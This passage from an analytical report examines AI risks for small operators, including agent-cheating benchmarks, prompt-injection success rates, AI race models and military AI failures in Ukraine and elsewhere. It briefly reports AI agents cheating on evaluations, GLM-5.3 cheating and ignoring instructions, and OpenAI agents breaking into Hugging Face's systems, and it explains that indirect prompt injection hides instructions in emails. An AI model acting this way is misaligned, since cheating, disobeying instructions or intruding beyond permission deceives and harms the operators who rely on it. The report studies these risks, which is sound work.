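| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open-weight | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models did badly, but the two worst models were closed, and the best open-weight model did slightly better than the worst Gemini 4. An operator therefore can't judge how well a model behaves by whether it is open or closed. The test has only 25 scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Even an agent that never cheats can make medical mistakes, such as misjudging a stroke. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

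The tracker also includes attacks. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Such attacks are deliberate misuse by an outsider, but an operator that connects a vulnerable model to its email bears the consequences. Open-weight models also differ in how well they resist attacks. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2, although it resisted newly designed attacks less well than the American closed models.

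Its successor, GLM-5.3, shows why both kinds of measure are necessary. The security company Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, which matters for misuse. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same evaluation. Cheating and ignoring instructions could harm an operator even if no one is trying to harm it.

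The Future of Life Institute's index grades developers rather than models. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which makes Qwen, a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator, whether a company protects its safeguards against fine-tuning, is directly relevant to operators who build on its models. Others, such as whistleblower protection and plans for existential risk, are only loosely related to whether a clinic's system will work. The grades also partly reflect how much a company discloses, and they cover evidence only up to 3 June, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A low grade is a reason for an operator to test more carefully, but the grades don't measure accidents.

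### When borrowing is the safer choice

Without a borrowed model, most small operators would have no model or a much worse one. A model trained from scratch on 400 emergency calls would have few if any examples of rare emergencies or of dialects from outside the main town. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 2019) found that starting from a broadly trained image model helped when labels were wrong or some categories had few examples. Small operators are likely to have both problems. An inherited fault has to be quite serious to outweigh that advantage.

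Operators can avoid some of the risks by changing the model less, as Penda did when it relied on instructions instead of fine-tuning. This works if the model already handles the language and the task. Instructions wouldn't have been enough for a Ugandan language that the model barely knew. In such cases, being able to alter open weights is valuable.

Open weights also let an operator fix a fault without waiting for the original developer. The operator can retrain the model, keep using a version that passed its tests, or add separate safeguards. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A low refusal rate can even be useful. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

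These are good arguments if the operator has engineers. An ambulance service without engineers can't do much with the freedom to retrain a model, and it still has to protect the server. It would probably be safer paying for access to a model that outsiders have tested well, provided that the model interprets callers accurately and dispatchers can keep working when the connection fails.

### When many operators share one model

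Sharing a model can also defeat a safeguard that looks independent. Suppose the ambulance service's system misses 5 per cent of strokes, and the hospital's admissions desk uses a second system that also misses 5 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both systems miss the same patient in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of cases. If they run the same model and it fails on the same patients, both miss 5 per cent, which is twenty times as many. In general, when each system misses a share *p* of cases and the correlation between their errors is ρ,

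share that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.6, about 3.1 per cent of strokes would get past both checks. The second check would then catch fewer than four in ten of the cases the first one missed, instead of 19 in 20.

Buying models from two developers may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models answered the same exam questions, so these results may overstate the problem for two systems that receive different information, such as a telephone call and a blood-pressure reading.

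Qwen models have more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, Munga reports, and Google's models have 83,000. These figures don't show how many operators depend on either family, since many of the derivatives may be unused. Fine-tuning may also have removed some of the original faults. But if Alibaba found a serious fault in Qwen, it couldn't correct the copies. It could publish a new model, but each operator would have to hear about it, repeat its fine-tuning and retest the result. The operators with the fewest staff would probably be the last to finish.

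With paid access, by contrast, one repair reaches every customer, but so does one bad update or suspension order. Services that planned to cover for each other could therefore fail on the same day. A service that bought a finished dispatch product may not know which model it uses, and so may not realise that a warning about that model applies to its own system.

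## Are actors who are behind in a contest more willing to skip safety work?

An operator may skip tests because it can't run them or because it would rather field the system sooner. The hypothetical ambulance service had few recorded calls and no evaluators, so it needed people and data more than another year. The managers of the V-22 Osprey could have run the tests they had planned but skipped most of them to save time, so they needed a later deadline.

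Competition mainly affects the second problem. An operator that is able to test will do so if the harm it expects to avoid outweighs the expense of the tests plus whatever it loses through delay. Having a rival increases that loss, perhaps most for whoever is behind. Several mathematical models of races examine whether this is so. They leave out budgets, so every actor in them could be safe if it were willing to be slow. They also apply only to operators with rivals. An ambulance service gains nothing by fielding its system before the next province does, but an army, a start-up or an AI developer may gain a great deal by being first.

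### Why a narrow lead makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

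Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success and therefore its payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, or 1 if that is lower. With enmity of 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The runner-up is even less careful in this equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice, but it loses, and only the winner's system can do harm.

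Weakness matters more directly if each team knows only its own capability. With *n* teams, each then chooses a safety level of

*c* ÷ (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8 and one with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. A weak team rarely wins, so it rarely has to live with the extra danger, and a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by a larger proportion. This is the model's closest approach to the claim that weaker actors are less careful. But the strongest team still wins, so the danger is greatest when even the strongest is weak.

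Knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 never cause a disaster when neither knows either team's capability. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when each knows both.

The assumption that only the winner can do harm may suit a race to build one decisive technology, but not ordinary operators. A company that releases a badly tested medical chatbot six months after its competitor can still harm its users.

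### When does a laggard gamble?

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a contest in which either side can cause a disaster. Two states compete for a military or political advantage, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state can wait, with some chance of learning more, or deploy either the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. Only a state at level 3 can deploy without any danger. A state's utility is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses. A disaster gives both states −1, which is always worse than losing.

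A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows what matters. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is the better choice if

(*w* + *d*) × *e* > *d*.

If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and the laggard's chance of winning is 20 per cent, the laggard gambles whenever enmity is above about 0.33. If its chance of winning is only 2 per cent, enmity has to be above 0.83, and if it has no chance of winning, it never gambles.

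In the full model, the laggard may also catch up by waiting, and the leader reacts to what it expects the laggard to do. The result still depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the less advanced technology ends the race. When both are high, the laggard cuts corners on safety, and catching up makes the race safer because the laggard can then achieve the same performance with a better-understood version of the technology. When either is lower, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. When enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. The results are similar if a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

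On this account, the weakest actors may be quite safe because they have given up on winning. The dangerous actors are those that are behind, desperate, and just capable enough to have a chance. A borrowed model could turn the first kind of actor into the second, because it increases what a state can do much faster than what the state understands. Stafford and colleagues similarly argue that openness can turn incapable laggards into capable ones.

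They also found that a partial safety improvement can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each deployment of the most powerful version available carries some chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both use a cautious version once they are level. If it is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A fix that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Backfiring is less of a concern at higher enmity, because the states may already be deploying their most powerful versions.

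### A follower that always races

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether competing AI firms could slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. A disaster cannot happen until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, one could end both firms' profits at any moment.

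In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may race, or it may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they can advance together at the speed of safety research, unless they are already too far ahead of it.

In a simple case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per unit of time whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one slows, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, because its rival stays at full speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.9, these losses are 0.1 and 0.2. If λ is below 0.1, the firms race. Between 0.1 and 0.2, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 0.2, slowing down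 can be worthwhile even if the rival never does, and racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

The three models disagree about followers largely because they make different assumptions about whose system is dangerous.

| Model | What the follower does | Whose system can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | Takes less care than the leader, but loses | The winner's |
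| Stafford and colleagues | Deploys early if it is hostile and capable enough, otherwise waits | That of any state that deploys before fully mastering the technology |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing equilibrium | Always races | The more advanced firm's, once it is ahead of safety research |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower adds no danger until it catches up, because it only reaches capabilities the leader already has. This is reasonable for dangers that depend on how powerful the best AI is, but it poorly describes accidents caused by bad fit or weak testing, which an operator can have with a model that everyone else has used safely for years. Stafford and colleagues' assumption that danger depends on what each actor understands is more realistic for these accidents.

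The models also differ on whether secrecy helps safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so a firm is less tempted to speed up if its rival will notice soon. When firms can hide new AI models for longer before release, restraint becomes harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk.

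### What people did in an experimental race

These results are about calculating players, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants online, with each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 points more whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

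A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each earned 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 points when the maximum was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent.

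Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often at a 90 per cent maximum than at 60 per cent, and that their general taste for risk would influence their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants included in the main regressions, the average share of Unsafe choices after the first round was 56 per cent at both the 60 and 90 per cent maximums. It was 64 per cent at the 10 per cent maximum, which the researchers added after seeing the other two groups' behaviour.

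The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, which can suggest hypotheses but is a weak test of them. The table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each extra step of lead. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none actually existed. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Analysis | Change in odds of Unsafe per step ahead | *p*-value |
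|---|---|---|
| Full model, including the player's first choice | 26% lower | 0.048 |
| Full model, without the first choice | 21% lower | 0.113 |
| Model registered in advance | 25% lower | 0.064 |
| Simpler model, including the first choice | 7% higher | above 0.1 |
| Simpler model, without the first choice | 11% higher | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first three rows apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In the full models, when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. One result just under the threshold, in one of two full models and for one kind of situation, isn't enough to support a general claim that falling behind makes people reckless.

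The game's rules may also have produced the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. Players who were behind may have chosen Unsafe because it earned more points, rather than out of fear. Actors who fall behind in real contests don't have this protection, because an army's untested drone can kill its own soldiers whether or not the army is winning.

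The evidence that players copied each other is better. In the simpler models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so, and the association remained in both full models. In the preregistered model, it was weaker and narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game. Every player also had the means to be safe, so the experiment provides some evidence about the effects of rivalry but very little about the effects of scarce resources.

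### Nuclear states that fear a first strike

Falling behind matters most to a nuclear state that doubts it could retaliate after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) develops a 2019 argument by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green that the surer a state is of its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A confident state has little to gain from fast but unreliable automation, while one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war may want a system that can respond without them. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, suggests that North Korea "or even Pakistan" might be more tempted than others. Similar insecurity could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers,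 since it may see its conventional forces as inferior to America's.

This resembles the case in Stafford and colleagues' model where losing is almost as bad as a disaster for the actor who is behind, though the weakness here is military rather than a shortage of money or testers.

Horowitz also gives the main counterargument, that "militaries want their systems to work." A system with serious safety flaws doesn't work well, and leaders want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. There is no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system, and armed forces increasingly understand that this limits how reliable such a system can be. In the United States, the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has been a major obstacle to adopting it.

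The argument is persuasive for armed forces that can tell whether a system works. It is less persuasive for a state that lacks the data and specialists to find out, because that state could want a reliable system and still field a bad one. There is also a trade-off between two kinds of failure. An automatic trigger can fail to fire after a real attack, or it can fire when there was none. A state that expects an enemy to destroy its command may worry more about the trigger not firing, and accept a higher chance of a false launch to avoid that.

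Horowitz says the evidence to settle this doesn't exist yet, since states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. Even when it does, it may be hard to interpret. Horowitz thinks autocratic leaders may also favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. If North Korea automated its forces, weakness and autocracy would both be plausible explanations.

### Knowing a little about AI

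An actor may also skip safety work because it trusts the system too much to think the work is needed. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge affects these mistakes. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants had to identify aircraft in a military scenario. They gave a first answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change it. Some participants read that the adviser was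 highly competent, and others that it was less so.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern carries over to organisations, a ministry with one enthusiastic official who has taken a short course may be in more danger than one where nobody trusts the technology. It is far from certain that it does, because the study measured whether individuals took advice about aircraft, not whether managers paid for tests.

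Fairly junior military staff would perform this task, and Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. A later comparison casts some doubt on that. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was closer to what its reliability justified.

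West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, so training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets had chosen a military career, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. All attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. They are also about as well resourced as trainee officers can be. An army that buys the same software without teaching its officers about AI might get results more like the public's.

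Good performance can make overreliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The staff of an operator that borrows an excellent model may therefore see so few mistakes in the first months that they stop looking for them.

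## What does the record of military AI show about fielding systems on thin data?

An army at peace has no examples from its next war, whereas an ambulance service that is short of test cases can usually get more by waiting, because people keep having strokes. Once the war starts, the enemy deliberately changes what the examples look like. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Russian crews put new paint and tyres on their aircraft. A drone might then fail to match the aircraft to its stored images, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

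Training data can also go out of date when the fighting moves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes a volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's defence ministry. In 2022 the team trained models to spot Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. The models became less useful after Russian forces withdrew from the north, because few of their vehicles then used those roads. The team turned to drone footage, in which the same tanks appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

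Even a developer with plenty of data needs time to adapt a system to new weapons. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type, the developers need about a week to record enough examples for retraining, and they can do it that fast only because Russia attacks so often.

Testing a system in only one environment, however carefully, can make it perform worse in others. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, consider a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment based on those tests fits it more closely to European conditions, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes.

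### Warning of an attack that has never happened

Missile warning has the worst shortage of examples. Satellites record real rocket launches and missile tests, so a developer can train a model on real examples of single launches. But as Horowitz points out, a warning algorithm would have to learn from simulations what a mass nuclear attack looks like.

A simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Oko did not use machine learning, but a model trained on simulations without such reflections could make the same mistake. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. He expected a real attack to involve many more, based on knowledge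 of American strategy that was not in the satellite data.

When real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system seldom makes an error. A system that checks for an attack once a minute and gives a false alarm on one check in a million will raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about one alarm in 500 will be real, even if the system never misses an attack. An operator can measure the false alarm rate during years of peace, but those years provide no evidence about whether the system would detect an attack.

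Horowitz accepts that a good algorithm could recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. The danger is that a state comes to trust the algorithm and removes its watch officers, or that an officer in Petrov's position believes a false alarm.

### Why smaller forces can field these systems anyway

Scarce data used to matter less to small armed forces because they could not afford military AI systems. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that general-purpose models have lowered the entry barrier for states with smaller economies. A small state that could not build its own model can now license one because Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use.

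Licensed language models are useful mainly for planning and intelligence. A drone needs a small vision model that runs on board, and these models have also become cheap. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by comparing camera images with stored ones in the 1980s. Ukrainian engineers now adapt free, open-source vision software, and The Decoder reports that one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian autonomous weapons use small computers that cost about $100.

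The cost of testing has not fallen with the price of the computer. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent takes 300 test flights without a failure. If each flight destroys a drone worth a hypothetical $500, the tests cost $150,000, as much as at least 1,500 guidance modules. Testing recognition on recorded footage is cheaper, but someone has to collect and label the footage. Ukraine's defence ministry lacked the staff to do this and relied on volunteers and private companies.

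### How well do the drones in Ukraine work?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures are estimates from people who make and use the drones, not results from a controlled trial, and the starting figure is uncertain. In 2024 The Christian Science Monitor cited a Ukrainian official who put the success rate without AI at 30–50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. For a typical unit, the gain may therefore be closer to a doubling than to a fivefold increase.

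Other accounts from 2025 were much less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using such drones at scale by June. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. CSIS had given an average of one kilometre in combat. Either better cameras or overoptimistic manufacturers could explain the difference. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

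*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small Ukrainian drones began using AI on a large scale in 2025 to steer themselves through the last part of an attack. Drones that can strike supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. These systems clearly work well enough to be worth using, but a Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones still regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, despite training on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. A German developer said that its model identified targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That appears to be the model's own confidence score, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

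None of these figures is an accident rate. A drone that locks onto a bus and destroys it may count as a success, and one that crashes harmlessly in an empty field is a failure. The operator may never learn which happened, because these drones guide themselves when jamming has cut the radio link that carries their video.

Label shift made the hypothetical stroke detector very unreliable on a general emergency line. It can also make a military system that is fairly safe at the front dangerous farther behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones.

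| Place | Share of vehicles that are military | Share of the system's targets that are military |
|---|---|---|
| Front line | 90% | 99% |
| Supply road | 10% | 67% |
| City street | 1% | 15% |

A force that tested the system only at the front would have no warning that most of its targets in a city would be civilian.

In most of the Ukrainian systems that CSIS describes, a person chooses the target and the software then follows it, which avoids many such errors. A Russian drone that killed three people when it exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have worked differently. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the attack to an experimental autonomous targeting system. According to Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026), the drone had no connection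 to its operator and chose its own targets.

The evidence about this attack is unusually good for a single incident because investigators had the wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) explains that they found an Nvidia computer and recognition software they could read. But the accounts all go back to one investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied partly on Ukrainian officials. The software may show what kinds of object the drone was searching for, but not whether the people who launched it over a city expected it to avoid civilians, or cared.

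### Libya and the armed groups

The best-known earlier case is weaker evidence. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating convoys the year before. The panel described weapons that could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target on its own in Libya, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer says a person has to approve each attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Kargu as deployed, which means that it is in service but does not show how it was used in Libya.

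Even if a drone attacked the convoys in Libya autonomously, the attack would not have been an accident, because the convoys belonged to the enemy and the drone's operators wanted them hit.

Mishra and colleagues warn that open-source models could make terrorist groups and militias more dangerous. The parts are cheap enough to make this plausible, but it is a prediction about capability, not a documented case. Islamic State used modified commercial drones in Iraq years ago, but people steered them. An armed group that deliberately attacks civilians with AI is misusing it. It would be an accident if the group's drone hit its own fighters or a village it meant to spare, and the group would have little reason to publish an inquiry.

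### A poor country with rich data

Ukraine is a good test of whether shortages of money, data and testing capacity always occur together. It is much poorer than its main allies and has been fighting a larger enemy since 2022. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukraine lacks investment, computing power and AI specialists. Yet its data on drone warfare is among the best in the world. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that this data includes millions of labelled video frames.

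Ukraine's testing is better than its budget would suggest. The defence ministry's team keeps a set of test images that do not overlap with the training data. They include tanks that are repainted, hidden in bushes or covered with anti-drone nets, so the team validates the model locally against the ways the enemy is likely to fool it. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers have also updated Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, within days while units were using it. Fast updates let Ukraine fix faults quickly, though Kreps warns that fielding software this fast leaves less time for training and stress tests.

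US warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, but a senior naval technology official admitted to keeping only "minuscule percentages" of it. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) adds that American combat data come mostly from overhead surveillance and wars against much weaker opponents. These data are a poor guide to a war in which both sides have drones and jammers.

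In 2022, Russian jamming in Ukraine cut the communications of the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, and ruined its reputation there. Skydio had designed the X2 to military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. This was a radio fault, not an AI error, but it came from the same kind of mismatch between the conditions a system was designed for and those it was used in. Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times and built a better drone. Money helped by paying for this access to local conditions.

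Ukraine therefore shows that poor operators do not always have thin data. For drones on its own front, it hardly counts as a resource-constrained actor, because it has the data and the means to test. But it acquired both through years of war, and a poor state at peace can buy the same $100 module without having any of the footage. The officer's complaint about missed tanks also shows that data alone is not enough.

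Sharing battlefield data could help other countries. In March 2026 Ukraine announced that allies could use its data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Allies can use the videos for training but cannot copy them, so Ukraine keeps control and its partners have to return for newer material. CEPA describes a secure environment where developers can train and test models on battlefield data, and a programme that lets foreign companies test their equipment in near-combat conditions.

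An ally that trains a model this way gets one fitted to Ukrainian fields, Russian vehicles and the current state of the war. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that such data lose value as conflicts change. The armed forces of a small tropical state could use the model without knowing how well it recognises a truck under jungle cover. To find out, they would need their own test images, which the scheme cannot supply.

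### Well-funded forces have killed the wrong people too

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but the Tornado's loss is a clear example of failing to fit an automated system to local conditions. A British inquiry found that the software had mistaken the descending aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar. The rules for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew's training had also focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

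Friendly aircraft far outnumbered the missiles that Patriot was there to stop. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and about 41,000 allied flights. If the system had misjudged one flight in 10,000, it would have endangered about four aircraft. The United States could easily have paid for narrower rules and better training, so a lack of money does not explain the deaths.

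Fifteen years earlier, the American warship USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Kreps reports that investigators found the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress, partly because they had not prepared enough for such conditions. Even a well-funded force with an excellent system can have too little realistic practice.

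### Accident or accepted cost?

In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred names found about 90 per cent to be correct. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

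If the officers' account is right, about 3,700 of those people had been marked wrongly. Checking several hundred names is enough to reveal an error rate of 10 per cent, so the army had the means to find the problem. It knew roughly how often the system was wrong and decided to use it anyway. Deaths from misidentification were an unintended but predictable result of that policy, and more testing would not have prevented them.

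Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, points out that nobody has published an evaluation of Lavender or of Gospel, another Israeli targeting system. Kreps adds that public reports do not make clear what data Gospel uses. The lack of a published evaluation is a good reason to distrust claims that these systems are precise, but it is not evidence of a particular error rate.

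Recent attacks on Kyiv are just as hard to classify. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, reports that, according to the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, Russian drones knocked off target by Ukrainian jamming now strike wherever they happen to be. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes one setting on which a jammed drone keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, and another on which it attacks anywhere. A strike on a flat may be an accident if jamming confused the drone's software, but the designers chose that result if they programmed the drone to hit something in the city when it could not find its target.

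Kryzhanivska cites an analyst who argues that Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a test range for AI guidance. This is one analyst's interpretation of a pattern of attacks, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising it. If it is true, Russia is getting realistic test data, and no count of accidents would include the harm from these tests because the victims are enemy civilians.

The public record shows how military AI fails, but it is far too patchy to compare failure rates in rich and poor forces. It gives more support to the idea that systems are dangerous where they fit local conditions badly than to the idea that poor forces are more dangerous in general. The record is also biased in favour of secretive states. The Patriot and Vincennes deaths are among the best-documented failures because Britain and the United States investigated them and published the findings. A poorer or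 more closed state that shot down its own aircraft could blame the enemy, and outsiders might never know that its software was at fault.

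## Do smaller and poorer operators of other dangerous technologies have more accidents?

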